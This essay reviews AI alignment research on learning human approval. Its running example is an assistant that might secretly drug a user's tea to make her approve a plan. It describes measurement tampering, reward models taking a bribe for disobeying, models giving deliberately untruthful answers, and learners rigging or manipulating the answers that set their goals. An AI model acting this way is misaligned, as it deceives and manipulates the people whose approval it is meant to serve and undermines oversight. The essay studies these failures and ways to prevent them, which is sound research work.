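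This is a mixed result for the tea. An assistant that tried several weak doses might leave useful evidence, such as a day when Ana said yes and then threw the tea away. But the right dose changes the brain state that produces her words, face and conduct, so all three agree. An assistant that got the dose right the first time would leave no failed attempts to learn from.

It is not entirely clear how close the methods came to the best possible result. On the diamond task, Roger and colleagues write in one place that none came close to a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that four did. They also used fixed examples, so nothing in the experiment was trying to escape detection. A post that introduced the work, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, calls measurement tampering probably the most important and tractable kind of latent knowledge problem. It is tractable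 partly because the designers know the true answer. To run the same experiment on approval, someone would first have to choose an interpretation of approval, and the experiment would then test whether a method could recover it.

### A rerun in 2025

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran the diamond and profit tasks with ACE as one of the methods. Unlike the earlier paper on CoinRun, this one explains how a version of the algorithm works, at least for sorting images or texts into two classes. ACE trains two classifiers on the same labels. It then finds the unlabelled examples on which the two disagree most and trains them to disagree about these more confidently. Someone has to specify the smallest share of the examples on which the two concepts could differ. With 1,000 recordings and a share of 10 per cent, ACE would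 pick 100.

The probe for failed tampering still did best, scoring 0.985 on the diamond and 0.961 on the stories. Its scores in 2023 were 0.95 and 0.86, but Daniels and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results because they suspect that random starting values and the order of the data made the difference. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamond. On the stories it did much better than simple training but worse than the probe. The language models in both tasks were tiny by current standards, with 350 million and about a billion parameters.

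For Ana, ACE's result may matter more than the probe's, because ACE used no measurements from the untrusted examples and needed no failed attempts. It still needs unlabelled recordings of altered approvers and a reasonable estimate of how common they are. If only 10 of the 1,000 recordings involved the drug, an assumed share of 10 per cent would make ACE train its classifiers to disagree about 90 ordinary ones. Daniels and colleagues found that ACE performs worse when the assumed share is too high. They also warn that the classifiers can learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

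The tampering tasks made it easy to choose between the two classifiers because tampering only makes bad outcomes look good. When the classifiers disagree, the one that labels the outcome bad must be right. That rule gives the right answer for the tea. But if the two classifiers had learned the earlier-self and reflective readings, the rule would choose the earlier-self reading and reject Ana's approval of the antidepressant.

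### Reward models and a hundred dollars

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested how a learned concept of good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar requests, which the tampering tasks don't test. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, they trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another. Each model had to pick which of two answers followed an instruction better. Some of the 69 pairs of training and test sets were simply far apart, such as programming and American history, while others were designed to catch a particular mistake.

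A model trained only on Python programming was right about 84 per cent of questions on American history. But another test offered a reward for disobeying. In a simplified example, the model is told to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer in capitals. They had apparently learned to recognise something like what a plausible person would do, which is take the money, rather than whether an answer followed the instruction.

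Clymer and colleagues compared the trained models with a crude rule, requiring no training on ratings, that picks whichever answer is more predictable to the original language model. Their main reward model agreed with this rule on 70 per cent of the test examples and with the correct answers on 66 per cent. One explanation they offer is that features common in the original training text stand out more to the model, though they call their evidence weak.

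Larger models did better on tests that were very different from the training data, but on average they did no better on tests designed to catch mistakes. Several techniques that read a model's internal activity improved on standard training, but even the best did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 hardest tests.

These models date from 2023, so their failures are weak evidence of how often a current reward model would take the bribe. The more lasting finding is that they could usually do the task. Given at most 650 examples of the test kind, or of a cleaned version of it, they nearly always got most of the answers right. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned some of this from the examples. Still, the result suggests that a model may be able to make a distinction and still not use it after training on ordinary ratings.

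A good average would not be enough for Ana either. Clymer and colleagues point out that a system trained with a reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a learned concept is wrong about only 1 plan in 1,000. An assistant that uses it to score a million plans will score about 1,000 of them wrongly. Because the assistant picks the plan with the highest score, it is much more likely than the average suggests to pick one that the concept wrongly rates highly.

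### What language models have already read

Ana's 10,000 ratings don't mention drugs, but a modern reward model starts out as a language model trained on court judgments, medical journals and many novels, so its full training data do cover drugged consent. This is the best reply to the claim that the data don't settle the tea case. Much of it is right, because such a model has very likely learned that people don't count a yes obtained by secretly drugging someone.

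The invented learner shows how this could help. Suppose its reading has the same effect as one "no" label for the tea. It would then start out giving drugged approval a 28 per cent chance of counting, and ordinary ratings couldn't undo the effect of the reading.

Unfortunately, errors in the ratings can push the learner back to the report reading. If Ana's finger slips once and she presses yes to something she dislikes, only the report reading fits that label. The learner expects 1 label in 100 to be wrong, so the slip raises the report reading from 22.5 to about 97 per cent, and the drugged yes counts again. A real model's reading might carry far more weight than one label, and would then take more slips to undo. But a large set of real ratings contains many errors, and they aren't all random.

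The text the model has read also contains more than one idea that fits the ratings Ana gave while sober. Training on those ratings could connect the score to valid consent, or to the simpler idea of a person who seems pleased. The reward models that preferred the $100 answer are a small example of training connecting the score to the wrong idea, even though the text they had read was surely full of people following instructions.

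### A plucked chicken

A model that applies the common verdict must still recognise the case, and whether it does depends on how the case is described. Stuart Armstrong tried a trick question on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, based on the old story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. One listener seizes "one of his fellows" by the neck and says the fellow can't be human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition.

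Claude agreed with the second listener and explained that being small or slow doesn't make anyone less human. It recognised the resemblance to Diogenes and advised the first listener to find a plucked bird instead of grabbing his neighbour, but did not consider that he might already be holding one.

This was a single informal trial, and "fellows" would mislead most human readers too. One reader replied that the people in the story would see the chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on. That defence is fair, but it also supports Armstrong's point that a sensible verdict on the wrong description is useless. A model given only a flattering account of Ana's new tea could have been trained on every court ruling about drugged consent and still have no reason to apply them.

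If a chatbot correctly tells an engineer that drugged approval doesn't count, she still doesn't know whether it acts on that rule. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) examined models that gave untruthful answers when the name "Bob" appeared in the question. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with the name "Alice", where the answers could be trusted. To a significant extent, the probes recovered the truth on hard questions that the models answered untruthfully when "Bob" appeared. So a network can contain the right answer while its output follows another rule.

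To find out which rule Ana's assistant acts on, the engineers would have to look at how it scores plans. They could hide two test plans among hundreds of ordinary ones. Both test plans cancel the dinner and end with Ana pressing yes, one after an honest explanation and the other after the drug. If both score 0.97, the assistant's judgments about consent aren't affecting its choices. If the plan that uses the drug scores 0.10, the engineers should repeat the test with the electrode, with the antidepressant, and with a description that never uses the word "drug". None of the experiments by Roger, Clymer, Daniels and their colleagues includes such a test or asks a model to judge approval that came from a drug, a threat or a change in someone's values.

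## Asking instead of guessing, and whose answer counts

An assistant that notices the problem with the tea while Ana is still sober can ask her what she meant by approval instead of guessing. An example with invented numbers shows why asking is usually worth her time. Suppose the learner assigns a 97.5 per cent probability to the readings on which a drugged yes counts, as it did before the engineers labelled any drug case. Drugging the tea gains 1 point if one of those readings is right and loses 1,000 points otherwise. Asking loses 0.1 points because it takes up Ana's time.

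| Choice | Calculation | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Drug the tea without asking | 0.97487 × 1 − 0.02513 × 1,000 | −24.2 |
| Leave the tea alone | | 0 |
| Ask sober Ana, and use the drug only if she says yes | 0.97487 × 1 − 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Drug the tea, then ask | −24.2 − 0.1 | −24.3 |

The learner should ask even though it is nearly certain that the drug is allowed. With these probabilities, asking beats acting whenever the possible loss is more than about 4 points. If Ana gives the wrong answer once in 100 times, asking is still worth 0.61 points, and it beats leaving the tea alone as long as she is wrong less than about once in 30 times.

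If the assistant asks a sober Ana, "May I put this in your tea?", she will say no, but perhaps only because she dislikes drugs. To tell the readings apart, it has to ask, "If I did this and you then pressed yes, would that yes count as your approval?"

Ana also needs enough ways to answer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies games in which an AI has to infer what a person wants from her actions. If she has fewer possible actions than possible preferences, and circumstances can adapt to what the AI does, then in some games every learning algorithm keeps falling short of the best achievable score. With two actions, the shortfall averages at least one-sixth of a point per round. A yes-or-no button gives Ana only two actions to distinguish four readings. She can make up for this by answering several questions, as long as her meaning doesn't change in the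 meantime.

Once Ana has drunk the tea, she will say yes whichever reading she meant. Her yes then has a probability of 1 under all four readings, so Bayes' rule leaves the learner's belief at 97.5 per cent. The assistant loses 0.1 points by asking and gains no information.

### An answer as evidence and an answer as the goal

An assistant has a reason to seek that worthless answer only if Ana's answer sets its goal, so that whatever she says counts as approval does count from then on. Suppose the assistant can earn 10 points by satisfying a standard that accepts drugged approval, but only 1 point by satisfying one that rejects it. In that case, asking her after the tea earns 9 points more than asking her before. The assistant could instead treat her answer as evidence of what she meant when she rated the coffee, which is already settled. Then the drug earns nothing, because the assistant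 learns nothing from a yes it could predict.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when a learner can gain by steering the answers it gets. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking earns 10 points and medicine earns 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own career by choosing which parent to ask.

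This learning process is *riggable*, because the learner's behaviour changes which goal it can expect to end up with. In an *unriggable* process, the learner cannot change the average of the goals it expects. An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stronger condition. Facts about the world determine which goal is right, or at least how likely each goal is to be right, and the learner's actions can only reveal those facts. If the child knows that its parents agree but not what they will say, its learning is uninfluenceable, and it gains nothing from asking one rather than the other.

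The weaker condition leaves room for manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with whichever colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals so that it is rewarded for losing, which is much easier. The process is still unriggable because each goal remains equally likely. Similarly, if Ana were equally likely to approve or disapprove of a plan, a drug that reversed all her opinions would leave the average answer unchanged.

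Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid, where an agent asks a parent by walking to that parent's square. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the riggable agent went to hear her answer before collecting the money, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without an answer, it counted each career as half right, so it took the money and credited itself with 4.9 points, although by the parents' standard it had earned −0.1. Ana's assistant could fail in the same way. If it expects her to rule out the drug, and treats the matter as half open until she does, it may never ask.

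Their remedy is to define the goal by an answer that the learner can't affect. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If its goal is to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written had nobody turned the agent on, writing in the envelope doesn't help. Ana's engineers could use the answer she would have given at six o'clock if the assistant had been off all day. The assistant would then learn nothing about that answer by drugging her at five.

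The remedy has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the process is almost certainly riggable, so the engineers would have to get a lot right in advance. They also note that if the process is "asking a parent", someone has to define "asking" and "parent". Similarly, someone has to define what counts as Ana's answer, which is much the same problem as defining her approval. And if she is depressed at six o'clock, the imagined answer is the one she would give while depressed, which is to refuse her antidepressant.

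Treating answers as evidence isn't enough either. The learner that took a drugged yes as one more ordinary label was using it as evidence, and the label still undid the engineers' "no". It went wrong because it assumed that Ana's answer depended on what she had meant. A learner can choose its own conclusions if it can cause an answer that it could have predicted with certainty and still changes its mind on hearing it.

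### Choosing whom to ask

Asking Ana works for the tea only if she is asked beforehand, and for the antidepressant only if she is asked afterwards. For some patients with brain stimulators, neither time is neutral.

The assistant could ask Ana's sister, her doctor or a panel of strangers, none of whom drank the tea. They can say whether they would count a drugged yes, and in clear cases their answer is probably the same as Ana's. In hard cases they disagree, so the assistant could behave like the child and ask whoever is most likely to say yes. Naming one person in advance prevents this. In the grid experiments, the well-behaved agent always took the mother's answer as correct, even when the father disagreed. This stopped the agent from choosing whichever parent would give the answer it wanted, but it gave no reason to think that the mother was right. An assistant that can drug Ana may also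 be able to drug her doctor, and if its goal is to get a yes from the doctor, it has an incentive to do so.

Since no person can review every plan, designers also want the machine to include a stand-in that judges plans as Ana would. In 2018, the alignment researcher Abram Demski compared this idea with an earlier fix for machines that tamper with their own scoring formulas. A machine that maximises the output of a formula may rewrite the formula so that it gives high scores. The fix is to have the machine judge each plan by its current formula, which generally gives a low score to rewriting the formula, however high the new formula's scores would be.

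Demski then took the same step with a human judge. A machine that maximises Ana's evaluation may drug her to improve it. If Ana instead judges the plan before the machine acts, she gives the drug a low score, and her enthusiasm after taking it doesn't count. Steven Byrnes retells the argument in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* and calls it promising in theory.

The difficulty is that a learned stand-in takes the present Ana's place, and it was trained on the same 10,000 sober ratings as everything else in the assistant. A stand-in that fits those ratings could score a plan by whether Ana would object on hearing it, or by whether it leaves her pleased. The two methods agree about every coffee order, but the second also scores the tea well. Judging the plan before the drug is given keeps the drug from affecting the judgment, but it doesn't teach the stand-in anything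 about drugs.

The engineers could improve the data by having Ana rate plans before the assistant carries them out. The labels would then at least measure what she says on hearing the plan. But both stand-ins would still fit the data unless some of those plans would alter her.

### An imagined supervisor

Byrnes thinks that people sometimes carry a stand-in of this kind. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and might get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The trick would impress the real Hugh later, but the Hugh in Alex's imagination is appalled as soon as Alex thinks of it, so Alex feels bad and usually drops the plan. Byrnes attributes this to an inborn reward that people get when they think of someone they admire approving of them. An assistant built similarly might find the tea unappealing because it imagines how Ana would react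 to the plan.

He offers this as evidence that such an arrangement can work in a capable mind, but says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe design. Other motives can outweigh Alex's pride. Alex's restraint also depends on his own belief about what Hugh values, which may be mistaken. One reader asked what would correct the imagined approver if it drifted from what is actually good.

Byrnes argues both sides of that question in a later essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist says that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, but that a far more capable AI could make plans where getting caught is barely conceivable, and would then lose this restraint. The optimist answers that some people try to be worthy of Jesus or a cartoon character, whom nobody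 can brainwash into admiring them. The pessimist replies that people do start behaving badly or irrationally when they lose contact with others or hold unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for decades and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble, and suggests that designers might be able to reduce an AI's need for checks by real people.

The pessimist seems to have the stronger argument in Ana's case. Consulting an imagined Ana has an advantage, since she can't drink the tea. But if the assistant has imagined her wrongly, only the real Ana can correct it, and a drugged Ana would "correct" it in favour of the drug. The assistant therefore has to check with her while she is sober, and no simple test can guarantee that she is.

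### Learners that defer to a mentor

Several mathematical results show that, under stated conditions, a learner can ask less and less often and still stay safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world works. Starting with the most probable, the agent collects models until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, β. It then picks the course of action with the best worst-case result across those models.

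The agent can also hand a decision to a *mentor*, who chooses the action for it. To decide whether to defer, the agent picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by their probabilities. It defers if following that mentor in that world is expected to earn clearly more reward than its own cautious plan, or if every plan could turn out to be worth nothing.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring falls towards zero. Their safety theorem shows that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, even one its designers didn't know how to describe.

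The proof uses an imaginary, pessimistic model that matches the true model of Ana's kitchen except that all reward stops forever once the assistant drugs her. Nobody has drugged her yet, so both models have predicted everything so far equally well, and the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the pessimistic model into account. The worst-case reward for drugging her is then zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The lack of drug cases in Ana's ratings protects her here, although it also leaves her engineers without a verdict.

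The β required depends on the agent's starting beliefs. The theorem limits the chance of failure to at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the starting probability of the true model and c is how probable the gloomy model is compared with the true one. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, keeping the chance of failure below 1 per cent requires a β of 99.999 per cent.

The invented learner shows what happens when β is too low. With β at 95 per cent, a pessimist would consider only the report reading (78 per cent) and the brain-state reading (19.5 per cent), because together they pass 95 per cent. The tea is acceptable under both. With β at 99 per cent, the pessimist would also have to consider the earlier-self reading, under which the tea is unacceptable.

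This also limits an informal argument that Cohen and Hutter make about wireheading. They imagine an agent that considers two explanations of its reward. The reward could be the number somebody types at a keyboard, or it could be how satisfied the agent's operators are. A pessimistic agent won't seize the keyboard, because that wouldn't satisfy the operators. Cohen and Hutter say they haven't settled the matter, and Ana's case shows a gap in the argument, since the drug both gets the button pressed and leaves her satisfied.

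In practice, the agent's models must also include the true world, and nobody can do the calculation for any rich set of models. The theorem also stops protecting against an event once it has happened. Once the assistant has put a sleeping pill in Ana's cocoa at her request, drugging her drink is no longer unprecedented. Giving her a drug that makes her approve of everything would still be unprecedented, but the pessimistic model for that narrower event may start with a lower probability, so the agent may need a higher β.

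### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe an agent that works without a list of world models. In each round, it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its score for the round is the chance that it avoids irreparable harm, and its overall score is the product of these chances, so small risks compound. An agent that is 99.99 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 rounds.

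The paper first proves that, in the worst case, any agent that asks more and more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. This is because situations may fall into a great many small regions, each with its own safe action, and an answer about one region may not help with the next. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a family of rules that ordinary learning methods can learn, a simple algorithm works. It mostly follows a standard learning method, but before acting, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If even that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. As the number of rounds grows, both its rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero.

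The proof assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe in this one. For situations x and x′, the loss of safety from using the mentor's action for x′ in x is at most L × distance(x, x′), where L is a constant. Suppose Ana has shown the assistant that it may pour vanilla syrup from a blue bottle into her tea, and an identical bottle holds the drug. Pouring the drug would be a catastrophe, so the loss is close to 1, and the assumption holds only if the two situations are at least about 1/L apart. The assistant must therefore already describe the situations in a way that takes account of what is in the bottle. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a detector for unfamiliar inputs could supply the distances, but such detectors can miss this kind of difference.

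The proof also assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed, but the drug changes Ana's. The engineers could restore the assumption by counting her brain state as part of the situation. Her policy would then include saying yes to everything when drugged, and an assistant that obeyed her in that state would be following its mentor perfectly.

Whether that counts as success depends on what the agent is compared with. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticise a common measure that judges an agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. By that measure, an agent that walks into hell does fine, because no other action would help it there. They instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point and may never go near hell. An assistant that drugged Ana and then did everything she liked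 would pass the first comparison, but it would fail the second if the reward properly accounts for what the drug did to her. They prove that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor under this stricter comparison, with similar assumptions, while asking for help less and less often. They think this may be the first such proof for a world with unlimited situations and no second chances.

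Agents that ask have done less well in experiments. Trinh and colleagues let an agent in CoinRun hand over single moves to an expert, another agent trained with the coin in random places. Over 1,000 levels, the agent did better with help than without, even when it asked very rarely. But when it asked based on uncertainty about its next move, it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual image worked better, though no better than asking at random moments.

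There was plenty of room for improvement. A method trained on the test levels, which designers normally couldn't use, did far better than one that asked for help at random. It asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't.

Asking late is worse in Ana's kitchen than in CoinRun, because Ana will say yes once she has drunk the drugged tea, while the CoinRun expert still gives honest advice when the agent is already at the wall. If drugging her takes five steps, from buying the drug to serving the cup, and the assistant has a 10 per cent chance of asking at each step, it will ask before she drinks only 41 per cent of the time.

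### When answers fall short

The wording of a question can influence the answer. This hardly matters for the tea, since a sober Ana would probably reject it however the assistant asked. It matters more when she has no view yet. Armstrong distinguishes values that a person has but hasn't expressed from values that aren't yet defined. Ana already has an objection to the tea, and asking brings it out. But she may not yet have a view on whether to count approval she gave after a device made her slightly more trusting, so her answer might depend on whether the assistant says "more trusting" or "less suspicious".

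In such a case, no fact about Ana determines the right answer in advance, so by the standard of Armstrong and colleagues her answers can't make the process uninfluenceable. When the assistant chooses the wording, it partly chooses the value. The engineers could fix the wording beforehand, but then they would be making that choice. Armstrong added in 2026 that people lack criteria for some forms of pressure that the future may bring. They have rules about threats, lies and drugs, but none for an assistant that predicts Ana so well that it can get any answer from her by choosing which true fact to mention and when.

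Ana may also fail to understand the plan. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a made-up phrase that no present-day supervisor could have an opinion on. Cohen and Hutter note that a person who would never stumble into a complicated disaster herself may not recognise one in someone else's plan. Their mentor therefore chooses actions instead of approving the agent's plans. Ana wouldn't drug her own tea, so she is safe as a mentor even if she couldn't spot the drug in a page of chemistry.

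Asking what she would do needn't limit the assistant to her abilities. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails a reward of one half. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

The assistant might also ask too many questions. If twenty numbers describe each situation, Plaut, Zhu and Russell's upper limit on questions grows roughly as the number of rounds raised to the power 81/82. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, that allows about 8,900 questions in 10,000 rounds. A real assistant might need far fewer, but the limit doesn't rule out questioning Ana in most rounds.

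An assistant can ask fewer questions by first looking for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for a missing requirement or ask a busy person. Each failed search lowers the chance that searching will ever work. Suppose the assistant starts out 80 per cent sure that Ana's records contain the answer, and each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it exists. The assistant should then be 67 per cent sure after one failure, 50 per cent after two and 33 per cent after three. Ana's 10,000 ratings contain no answer about the drug, so the assistant should soon stop searching and ask.

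*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers a robot that asks a person to choose between two options. She gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and each question causes a slight delay. The best policy is to ask for confirmation once before acting, because two independent mistakes are much rarer than one. But the drug makes Ana's answers wrong together, so ten confirmations after the tea are no better than one.

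The most important objection for powerful systems is that an AI may decide it has learned enough. If it asks only because it is uncertain, it will stop asking once it is confident, even if it is wrong. In the opening calculation, asking stops being worthwhile once the learner assigns a probability of less than about 0.01 per cent to the readings that forbid the drug. That probability starts at 2.5 per cent. If the learner gives a mistaken yes its usual weight, one such answer lowers the probability to about 0.026 per cent, so the learner asks again. A second lowers it to less than 0.0003 per cent, and the learner then drugs the tea without asking.

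Cohen and Hutter's agent partly avoids this. It asks less often about familiar things, but however many questions about coffee Ana answers, its pessimistic model of the drug stays just as probable relative to the true model. It stops being cautious about the drug only when someone sets a precedent. Designers could also require the assistant to ask before any action on Ana's brain, however confident it is, but somebody would have to define what counts as acting on her brain and whether that includes giving her coffee.

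### When nobody can answer

If Ana is unconscious, or the engineers have no one whose answer they trust, the assistant should leave the tea alone given the stakes above, since doing nothing is worth 0 and acting is worth −24.2. If the possible loss were less than about 39 points, perhaps because the drug wore off within an hour, the same calculation would favour drugging her without asking. An assistant that decides by the worst case would still refuse, because she is worse off under one of the four readings.

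The calculation leaves out an advantage of waiting, which is that Ana can still answer tomorrow if the assistant leaves her brain alone. A permanent drug would destroy the only source of a better answer. The engineers can also decide not to build the assistant. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

Refusing to act isn't always the cautious choice. If Ana is unconscious after an accident and needs a sedative before surgery, doing nothing could kill her. For a pessimistic agent, every option may then have a terrible worst case, and Cohen and Hutter's agent would defer to a mentor who isn't available. Hospitals handle such emergencies by following patients' earlier instructions and rules set in advance. Ana's engineers would need to write similar defaults while she can still read them and object.
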